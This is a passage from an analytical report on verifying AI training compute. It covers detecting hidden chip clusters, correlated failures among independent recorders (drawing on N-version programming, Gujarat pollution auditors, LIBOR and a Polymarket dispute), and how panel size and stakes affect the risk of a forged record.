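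An unexplained remainder doesn't prove cheating, because chips also break down, wait for repairs and repeat work after a crash. Meters can confirm that some chips were idle. For whatever is still unexplained, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

It's unclear whether anyone could get the unexplained share below 3 percent. The 6 percent error that Larsen and Dean hope to reach would equal 1.9 × 10^25 operations at this site. That may well be accurate enough to show how a company divides its compute, but not to rule out a single run at the EU's threshold.

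Another option is to make the unexplained chip-hours useless for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers to customers but not the huge updates that chips exchange when training a model together. At 40 percent utilization, one such group would need over six years to do 10^25 operations, so recorders could largely ignore what it did in a single quarter. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need access to the building to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

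### Finding chips outside the recorded sites

Even a perfect record of one site doesn't cover any others. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the tap for data center cables, exclude undeclared computers from the scope of their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalog of 28 ways to check such restrictions, likewise puts methods for finding covert projects in a separate group.

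At the speed and utilization in the example, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days. A search has to be able to find a cluster of that size.

One approach is to keep a register of large clusters and their owners. Erben and colleagues suggest compiling it from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was buying 350,000 H100 chips, and from mandatory reports by owners and chip sellers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. The example site has exactly that peak speed and could finish a run of 10^25 operations in under three days. A cluster a tenth as large would have been below the reporting threshold and could have finished the same run in only a month.

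Existing lists are far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI identified data centers holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The 3,200 chips for a hidden run would be about 0.1 percent of that last group.

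New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced ones, three companies supply the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the system started.

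Inspectors could also check random samples of registered chips, as Baker and colleagues propose. If a developer had moved 3,200 of its 200,000 chips to a secret site, inspectors who checked 200 would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If nobody suspected a particular developer and inspectors sampled from all 20.2 million chips, they would need to check about 19,000 for a 95 percent chance. But sampling can't reveal a chip that was never registered.

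Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because a developer could spread a training run over many small ones. Baker and colleagues consider a stronger measure: chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive permission. An undeclared cluster would soon become useless, but the chips would have to resist tampering, which remains a major technical problem.

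Satellites can spot large data centers, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may fail below that. Satellites might therefore miss a cluster of 3,200 chips, especially if its owner put it underground or inside an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined developer can evade them. But evasion is risky too. Few companies know how to build an underwater data center, for example, and their employees could reveal the project.

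Power records have a similar weakness, since many other businesses use as much electricity as a small cluster. Erben and colleagues would use satellite monitoring and energy tracking only on high-risk companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud, partly because these methods are intrusive.

For rented chips, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers with access to a large amount of compute, and to find out who ultimately owns each customer and what the chips are for. Banks already make similar checks to prevent money laundering. The regulator could then ask whether any of these customers had released a model in Europe without notifying the Commission.

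This seems to be one of the more practical options, but it faces the same legal obstacle as collecting cloud records, because about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. A customer could also stay below the limit by renting 320 chips from each of ten cloud companies, unless the companies pooled their records. Identity checks don't apply to a developer that owns its data centers.

### People who would know

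A hidden training run needs engineers, and a hidden data center also needs builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 in Google's paper on Gemini.

Their plan for whistleblowers would work even if the developer watched its staff closely. The developer would regularly send employees to an office that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. There, employees would use a supervised computer to read the developer's declarations about their own work. An engineer who had spent March on an unlisted training run would notice the omission. Meters at the declared sites couldn't detect that run if it took place elsewhere.

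Such a program could start quickly because it needs no new technology. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in rewards. The AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues let the enforcement authority decide whether AI companies need anything more.

Interviews can reveal an omission even when the employee doesn't mean to disclose it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would extend interviews to air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors. It also proposes monitoring the chip repair trade and running sting operations against people who try to buy untracked chips or set up secret clusters.

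Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programs and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds "severe limitations" when the stakes are high, because the party under inspection can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only loyal people. That objection is strongest when the party is a government, which can threaten its citizens. A company's engineers can resign and join a competitor, so the more optimistic view seems reasonable for a private developer. But it will become less reasonable as AI does more of the engineering, since fewer people will know what a company is training.

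National intelligence agencies can investigate without the developer's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from intelligence agencies. But an intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal what it knows, because the evidence could expose a source. This secrecy also makes the agency hard to use as a recorder, since the other recorders can't tell whether its observation is independent of theirs.

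### Whether large runs are still hard to hide

Nobody can watch every place where a chip might be running, so no honest group of recorders could sign a statement that nothing is missing from the records. They could sign a narrower statement, such as that no unrecorded run above 2.5 × 10^25 operations took place at a certain site between January and March.

People often reply that the narrower statement is enough, because dangerous models need more chips than a developer could hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that raising their cutoff from thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands may be practical, since frontier development was already close to that scale in early 2025.

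Kaplan's statement that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations makes this reply less convincing. With the same chips and utilization as before, smaller runs would have these requirements:

| Size of the hidden run | Unexplained share that could conceal it at the example site | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32% | 32,000 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 9.6% | 9,600 |
| 10^25 | 3.2% | 3,200 |
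| 10^24 | 0.32% | 320 |

Satellites should be able to find 32,000 chips in one place, but a cutoff of hundreds of thousands of chips would miss them. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted by backslashN, that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations would need a cluster close to the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, and the developer could use half as many chips if it was willing to wait six months.

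backslashN applies this to a proposal called Plan A, which would let developers publish their algorithms on the grounds that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under monitoring. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough.

The table somewhat understates what a completely secret project would need, because it counts only the training of the finished model. A newcomer would also need chips for the experiments that lead up to it. But an established developer can do those experiments openly and hide only the final training, so the table's smaller numbers are the relevant ones for a regulator deciding whether to trust such a developer's records.

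Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impractical sooner than tracking new chips or supervising known ones. A cluster of 320 chips would fit in an ordinary server room. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that people can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. They don't expect it to prevent runs of a given size indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

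## Why recorders who look independent can fail together

Even if recorders cover every building that matters, a threshold rule protects the record only when few enough recorders are faulty. The argument's fifth premise is that this condition holds. The natural defense of this premise, that seven separate organizations are unlikely to go wrong at the same time, depends on their failures being independent.

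A threshold rule that tolerates two faulty recorders works whether they failed for unrelated reasons or because the same person bribed both. Independence matters for predicting how often more than two will fail.

### What independence means

Two recorders fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has. If A and B are the two failures, this means

P(A | B) = P(A),

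where the left side is the probability of A given that B has happened. The chance of both failures is then P(A) × P(B). If each recorder is wrong about one entry in a thousand, both are wrong about one in a million. With more than two recorders, the same multiplication has to work for every group of them. The definition is about errors, not readings. Honest recorders of one training run should report similar values because they are measuring the same thing.

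A common-cause failure occurs when a single event makes several recorders wrong together. Separate ownership prevents only some of these failures, since two companies with different shareholders may depend on the same customer. Meta was referring to separate ownership when it said that two companies would have to collude to falsify the log Cloudflare keeps for it. Separately written software can still contain the same mistake. Separate locations protect against a fire, but recorders in seven cities may all have to obey the same court.

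Machines can also fail together. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration disturbed all three parts of a system that engineers had triplicated for safety.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Its predicted reliability depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

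Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. All worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

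Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. In fact, two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight failed at once.

Assuming that programs fail independently can be misleading. For example, Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests. Program 20, from Irvine, failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall, but it failed all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently at the same rates, they would probably never have failed the same test.

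The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students largely had trouble with the same parts. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for these errors.

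Recorders of training compute could also share mistakes. Seven teams could all assume that a developer used 16-bit arithmetic when it used 8-bit, or mistake a chip's "utilization" reading for the share of its peak speed. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, since it involved one problem and short programs written mostly by inexperienced students. Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Voting may still make a system more reliable, but by less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

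Writing many versions of the same program used to be expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again. But if seven recorders have the same AI model write their software, the seven programs may share mistakes, as if one programmer had written them all.

A long record without errors wouldn't prove that recorders are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Suppose two recorders would both be wrong on one entry in a million if they were independent, but a shared weakness raises the rate to one in 10,000. With one entry a week, they would still have a 95 percent chance of getting through ten years, or 520 entries,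 without a joint error.

### Auditors whom the factory chose and paid

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories had good reason to want low readings, because the regulator punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about 10 percent of the factories.

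Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover the work.
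3. Engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. About 44 percent of the colleges' readings exceeded the limits, so the auditors must have missed or hidden roughly two-thirds of the violations. Many auditors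 probably never took all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would have cost around $800 to do properly.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the plants also reduced their pollution. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the program.

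Forty-two separate audit firms took part in the first year. The way plants hired them gave them all the same reason to report low readings, so they didn't have to conspire. Adding more auditors of this kind would have made things worse. If each auditor misses 65 percent of violations and they decide independently, a majority vote of five misses about 76 percent.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes mostly as a package, so they can't say which mattered most. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges'.

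The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A college could typically test the same chimney about ten days after the auditor, but nobody can take new measurements of a training run after it ends. The person checking a recorder would need a second instrument running at the same time, or enough saved data to replay part of the run. A frontier developer could also offer far more for a favorable reading than a textile factory could.

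### How banks moved an average that ignored outliers

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a family of interest rates used in loans and financial contracts worldwide. Every day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they believed they could borrow from other banks. The *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, describes the calculation. Until February 2011, the US dollar panel had 16 banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the remaining eight. Like a median, this average stays within the range of honest submissions even if up to four banks lie.

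They could still move it within that range. Suppose the honest submissions run from 3.00 to 3.15 percent in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 3.075. Now the bank that should have submitted 3.11 submits 2.90. The calculation discards the false figure, but that figure takes one of the four discarded low places, so 3.03 moves into the middle group and the average falls to 3.065. If the four banks between 3.08 and 3.11 all do this, the average falls to 3.035.

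A change of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000 on $10 billion over three months. Barclays's traders knew each day how much they would gain or lose from a change of that size.

According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) to UBS, the bank's traders acted on this knowledge between 2005 and 2010. They made more than 800 documented requests to the colleagues responsible for the bank's yen submissions. Four traders sent over 1,000 more to 11 brokers at six firms. These brokers were in regular contact with other banks on the panel. One trader also made over 80 requests directly to people at four of those banks. UBS paid brokers £15,000 a quarter for at least 18 months for their help. One trader planned to change the bank's submissions in "small drops" to avoid suspicion. UBS's internal auditors examined the business area five times without detecting any of this.

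Banks could also distort the rate without talking to one another. During the financial crisis, a high submission suggested that a bank was having trouble borrowing. Newspapers noticed that Barclays's submissions were higher than other banks' and asked whether it was short of cash. Barclays thought the others were submitting unrealistically low rates, but its managers told staff to lower theirs too. Every bank had the same reason to look healthy, and dropping the four lowest submissions can't correct the rate when most banks on the panel submit rates that are too low. A later review of the FSA's handling of the matter concluded that the regulator should have considered that banks were likely to do this.

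Banks felt pressure to match one another partly because anyone with access to the published data could see what each bank had submitted. Recorders of compute could face similar pressure if a developer's supporters attacked whichever one reported the highest figure. To reduce this pressure, recorders could submit commitments first and publish their individual observations some months later.

LIBOR submissions were also judgments rather than measurements, which makes lying hard to prove. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of the traders Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. According to 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025), the trial judges had wrongly told juries that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be an honest assessment, when that was for the juries to decide. The case shows the risk of asking recorders for opinions, though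 not that the banks' conduct was harmless. A recorder that dishonestly lowers its utilization estimate from 40 percent to 30 percent can defend either number, whereas a false chip count is easier to disprove.

### A disputed vote about Ukraine

The betting site Polymarket settles questions with a dispute-based oracle. When someone challenges a proposed answer, holders of a digital token called UMA can vote, with votes weighted by the tokens they have staked. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with about $7 million in trading that asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. In March, someone proposed "yes" although the countries had reached no such agreement. Someone else challenged the answer, but the vote upheld it.

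CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one person used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25 percent of the vote. But cryptonewz (2025) reported a voter with about 1.3 million tokens, and said UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported that Polymarket defended the voting process.

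Even if the larger figure is right, that voter couldn't have won alone. An answer needs 65 percent of the votes to pass, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets. But the top five wallets held 45.6 percent of the votes and the top 13 held more than 65 percent, so a small group could have decided the result. Nobody has shown whether the other voters colluded, followed the largest holder or read the question differently, so this is weaker evidence than the court-tested and experimental cases. Disputes are also unusual. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, about 1 percent.

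Recorders of AI compute would be named organizations with one signature each, so nobody could buy votes on an open market. But one investor could own several of these organizations. Nechepurenko does not assume that each blockchain address has a separate owner, and whoever compiles a list of recorders would need to avoid the same assumption about organizations.

The voters also had no private knowledge of what Ukraine had agreed to, so they relied on other people's accounts, like the recorders who copy a developer's file. Another market described in *SoK* depended on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility. The two countries disagreed and no neutral party could visit the site, so more voters wouldn't have helped.

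Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can independently check a vote that is final. In their design, anyone who thinks the result is wrong can put up a deposit and send the result to a separate reviewer, who can take the stakes of those who voted for a false answer. Anyone who disputes a compute record could similarly appeal to inspectors with access to the data center, as long as the inspectors don't come from the same pool as the recorders.

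### Who the recorders would be

A panel might include two cloud companies that own shares in the developer, two audit firms the developer pays, a chip maker that sells to it, and two agencies of its home government. These are seven separate organizations, and the rule requires signatures from five of them.

The five companies all benefit when the developer grows. If a low compute figure would help it avoid regulation, each has some reason to accept that figure, and five signatures are enough. As with the banks in the financial crisis, they wouldn't have to coordinate. They may still be honest, since an audit firm has a reputation to protect and a cloud company would lose revenue by issuing a false bill. But their failures wouldn't be independent, so a designer shouldn't multiply their individual failure rates.

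The chip maker also sells to the developer's competitors, so it has less reason to protect one customer than to keep regulation light for all of them. It can probably give a reliable count of the chips it delivered, since that count has to match its sales records, but it has little incentive to find out how customers use the chips.

Government agencies don't depend on the developer for income, but they may share a political interest in its success. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in the United States and China appear to have retreated from more ambitious AI rules because they fear falling behind each other. Under an international agreement, a government might even want its own developers to understate their compute. Two agencies of the same government could also receive the same order or lose their budgets together. Pairing an American agency with a European one would reduce this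 risk, though American companies on the panel would still have to obey American courts.

Including someone who loses if the developer's figure is too low, such as an expert nominated by a competitor, would also help. This expert might exaggerate, but in a median an error in the opposite direction partly offsets the others, which can be even better than having independent errors. The expert would have to keep the developer's secrets from the competitor, and both companies might still prefer a record that understates the size of the whole industry.

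### Who should appoint, pay and dismiss them

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Even an audit firm that is a separate company with no shares in the developer risks losing a major client if it reports a violation. In Gujarat, neither separate ownership nor the three-year limit prevented false readings. If a developer chooses its audit firms, pays them and can replace them, it would be safer to count them all as one recorder. An auditor who comes once a year will also mostly read logs of training runs that have already ended.

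The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If they stayed long enough, they could watch a training run as it happened, and the developer couldn't threaten to hire someone else. But they would all work for one government, so a single instruction could affect them all. Audits and government evaluators have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both.

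In a system modeled on the Gujarat experiment, developers might pay into a common fund in proportion to their compute. A body they don't control would draw recorders at random from a list of qualified organizations and pay them a fixed fee for a fixed term. Other organizations, which couldn't win the same contracts, would check a fifth of the entries, and recorders whose readings prove accurate would earn a bonus. A recorder would lose its place only for a stated reason, after a hearing in which the developer has no vote.

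A developer would worry about its secrets, so it could be allowed to strike a few names from the list before the draw, which would give it much less power than choosing its own recorders. The list would need to be fairly long, though. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but if only three organizations could monitor a frontier data center, each would expect to work for the same developer again before long, and random assignment would achieve little.

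### Why different kinds of evidence help

Suppose a panel already has a power meter and can afford one more recorder. A second meter would miss most of what the first one misses, such as power drawn through an unmetered cable. An office where employees can report violations is far less precise and can't measure chip-hours at all, but an engineer could still report a training run she worked on, even if its power came through that cable.

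A developer might want to pass off a run of 3 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25. If seven meters of the same type record the run, it can look for one trick that works on all of them. It has a harder job if the records are a meter, a cloud bill and interviews with its engineers, because it has to tamper with the meter, persuade the cloud company to issue a false bill, and get the engineers to tell a consistent false story. Succeeding at one of these doesn't make the others much easier.

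Different kinds of evidence can still depend on the same assumption. Converting a cloud bill or a power meter reading into a number of operations requires an estimate of utilization, so a bad estimate would affect both results. A threshold rule also can't average an invoice with an interview, so different kinds of evidence are harder to combine.

The rule can still treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red, which kept the trains safe before anyone knew which program was wrong. For a compute record, the equivalent of a red light would be an inspection or a delay in releasing the model.

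### How independent RAND's six layers are

The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues relies on this kind of diversity. They describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent." The layers do use different mechanisms, but several of them could fail for the same reason. Their own account of each layer's requirements and weaknesses suggests at least these common causes:

| Event | Layers it could defeat together |
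|---|---|
| The developer trains in an undeclared building | Network taps, power sensors and chip features that only keep logs |
| The verifier's own computers have a security flaw | Network taps and power sensors, which both need trusted computers to analyze their data |
| The few people who know about a run are loyal or afraid | Whistleblower programs, interviews and some intelligence work |
| The developer or its government shuts outsiders out | Nearly everything except intelligence work |
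| A chip supplier builds in a back door | Chip features, and the verifier's computers if they use the same supplier |

The six layers therefore look more like two groups, one that depends on equipment at known sites and one that depends on people. Layers in different groups are more likely to be independent than layers in the same group. A flaw in a network tap has little to do with whether an engineer will talk to an inspector. But an engineer who refuses to speak in an interview probably won't use a whistleblower program either, so adding that program to interviews provides less protection than it would if the two failed independently.

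Even the two groups share a weakness, since both depend on some access that a government could refuse. The refusal would be visible, and Baker and colleagues would allow inspectors to presume a violation. Such a visible failure is much less dangerous than a shared failure that produces a false record.

For now, "largely independent" is a judgment about designs, because many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested under attack. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for red teaming, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. A red team could borrow Knight and Leveson's method and, for example, hide 200 small training runs in a data center with both network taps and power sensors. If each layer missed 20 runs and the failures were independent, we would expect both to miss the same run about twice. If both missed the same 15, the second layer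 would add very little. Failure rates of 10 percent are high enough to measure this way, unlike the tiny ones that concerned Butler and Finelli.

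## How many recorders are needed and how many would have to collude

About seven recorders seem to be enough for records that need a vote. Four or five of them would have to collude to forge an entry, and adding more recorders would do little about failures that affect the whole panel. These conclusions depend on guesses about how often recorders are corrupt, since nobody has run such a panel for AI compute.

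### Panels of different sizes

Under a majority rule, more than half of the recorders must sign a value. An Offchain Reporting network that tolerates f faulty recorders requires only f + 1 signatures. The table shows how many recorders would have to collude to forge a value or block every value under each rule.

| Recorders | Majority: forging | Majority: blocking | Offchain Reporting: forging | Offchain Reporting: blocking |
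|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 31 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 11 |

Breidenbach and colleagues expect Offchain Reporting networks to have exactly 3f + 1 recorders, where f is the number of faulty recorders a network can tolerate, because other sizes include recorders that don't increase f. A network of five or six recorders tolerates only one faulty recorder, the same as a network of four, so two colluding recorders can forge a report in any of them.

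A panel with an even number of recorders can tie under a majority rule. If ten recorders split five to five, neither side has the six signatures it needs, so five recorders can block an entry, although it takes six to forge one. With nine recorders, five can do either, so adding a tenth makes forgery harder but not blocking. With eleven, blocking also takes six. Accepting five signatures out of ten would avoid ties, but then two contradictory values could both pass. Offchain Reporting avoids this with ten recorders because seven must agree on a result before anyone signs the report.

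### The chance of a forged record

Suppose that each recorder is corrupt with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others, and that corrupt recorders all sign whatever false value the developer wants. A rate of 10 percent would be optimistic if the developer chose and paid the recorders. In Gujarat, auditors hired that way falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of their readings.

The chance that at least k of n recorders are corrupt is

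P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i recorders out of n. For a three-of-five rule this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent.

If we assume a 5 percent chance that a common cause, such as a shared owner or a court order, corrupts every recorder at once, the chance of a forged record rises from P to 0.05 + 0.95 × P.

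| Signatures that suffice | Independent corruption only | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 5.3% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 5.0% |
| 16 of 31 | under 0.000001% | 5.0% |
| 2 of 4 (Offchain Reporting) | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 of 7 (Offchain Reporting) | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 of 10 (Offchain Reporting) | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 11 of 31 (Offchain Reporting) | 0.013% | 5.0% |

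Because of the common cause, going from seven recorders to 31 lowers the risk of forgery only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below 5 percent. If corruption were independent, 31 recorders would make forgery almost impossible. Lowering the chance of the common cause from 5 to 4.7 percent would reduce the risk for a panel of seven more than adding any number of recorders.

Nobody has data to test the 5 percent assumption for recorders of AI compute, but nuclear engineers have counted similar failures for decades. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, found 268 common-cause events at US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2015, against about 7,493 independent failures. Common causes therefore made up 3.5 percent of all failure events. In the model above, a panel of seven averages about 0.67 independent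 corruptions and 0.05 common-cause events per record, so common causes make up about 7 percent. This makes the assumption about twice as pessimistic as the nuclear data. But recorders, unlike pumps, can be bribed, and they might share more weaknesses than pumps do.

The nuclear data also suggest that a common cause often leaves part of the group working. Only 56 of the 268 events disabled every component, including 34 of 61 events in pairs but only 2 of 32 in groups of eight. If a common cause reaches only some recorders, a larger panel can help. For example, if it corrupts each recorder independently with probability 0.3, it captures a majority of seven recorders 12.6 percent of the time, but a majority of 31 only about 1 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.5, it captures a majority half the time with either panel. More recorders therefore help against weaknesses that most of the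 panel doesn't share, such as a fault in one brand of meter, but not against an order that nearly all of them have to obey.

After the first few recorders, it makes sense to spend money on removing the weaknesses they share. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat built-in redundancy. Their rate can fall, though. Ma and colleagues note that recent updates to the database of common-cause failures leave out the years before 1997 because these events had become much less frequent since 1980.

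Baker and colleagues grouped verification methods that rely on similar assumptions into layers. A designer could group recorders the same way by listing the assumptions each one depends on, such as "the meter on the north cable reads correctly" or "the developer doesn't decide who pays us". Recorders that share an assumption should count as one against the risk that it is false. A panel of seven might turn out to have only three independent members, in which case replacing two of the others with independent recorders would help more than adding ten that share the same assumptions.

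### What a bribe would cost

A developer that wants a false record won't wait for recorders to become corrupt by chance. Let G be what the false record is worth to the developer and L what each recorder stands to lose by signing it. A recorder that cares only about money will want more than L, so buying k signatures costs more than k × L. Bribery doesn't pay if

k × L > G.

Suppose G is $1 billion, perhaps because the record would let the developer release a model months earlier. With k = 4, each recorder must have more than $250 million to lose.

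If a false record is worth $1 billion and four recorders must collude to produce it, each needs about $250 million at stake to make bribery unprofitable, which is a lot for an inspection company or a university laboratory. Recorders can lose both a deposit and future income, which Chainlink's 2021 white paper calls "future fee opportunity". A recorder that expects a profit of $5 million a year for ten years has $50 million at stake, so bribing four such recorders would cost about a fifth of what the false record is worth. The deposit a recorder can lose may be far smaller. When Chainlink introduced version 0.2 of its staking system in 2023, the penalty for an operator was 700 LINK tokens. One token would have to be worth about $357,000 for four such penalties to add up to $1 billion.

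A larger panel solves this if each new recorder brings its own money or reputation, since 16 signatures at $62.5 million each also come to $1 billion. But if the panel shares a fixed pool of fees, adding members leaves each with less to lose. If W is the total at stake, each of n recorders has a share of W/n, so buying a majority costs only slightly more than W/2, however many recorders there are. To resist the $1 billion bribe, a panel of seven would need $1.75 billion at stake, and one of 31 would need about $1.94 billion.

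The condition also assumes that a corrupt recorder always gets caught. If the chance of discovery is d, the recorder expects to lose only d × L. With d = 0.2, each of the four would need $1.25 billion at stake. Discovery would hurt the developer too, though. If it would cost the developer F in fines and lost business, the condition becomes

k × d × L > G − d × F.

With F = $2 billion and d = 0.2, the necessary stake falls to $750 million per recorder. With d = 0.5, the developer expects to lose as much as it gains, so the lie wouldn't be profitable even if recorders signed for free. Raising the chance of later discovery is therefore better than demanding enormous deposits. Somebody could check an entry years later using the hashes that recorders collected at the time and the data behind them.

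Colluders also have to keep the collusion secret. If each of four organizations has an independent 10 percent chance per year of leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks within five years is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. At 2 percent per year, it is 67 percent. The lower leak rate may be closer to reality, since UBS's internal auditors missed years of written requests. A careful briber would also approach each recorder separately, so that a recorder that confessed could expose only its own bribe.

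#### Paying the first recorder to object

Chainlink's white paper proposes a way to make it more expensive to keep collusion secret. Recorders put down deposits, and after each report they may raise an alarm in a randomly assigned order. An alarm sends the report to a slower but more reliable second panel. If that panel finds the report false, the recorder that raised the alarm first receives the deposits of everyone who signed the report.

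If each of seven recorders deposits D and four of them sign a false value, the first to object would collect 4D. The briber therefore has to offer that recorder more than 4D to stay silent, and then offer the same to the next in line, who could now object and collect the 4D instead. Paying all seven costs 28D, whereas compensating four recorders for their deposits would cost 4D. To resist a bribe of $1 billion, each deposit has to be about $36 million instead of $250 million. For a given deposit size, the bribe needed grows with the square of the number of recorders. In Chainlink's example, 100 recorders with $20,000 each, or $2 million in total, could resist a briber with $100 million.

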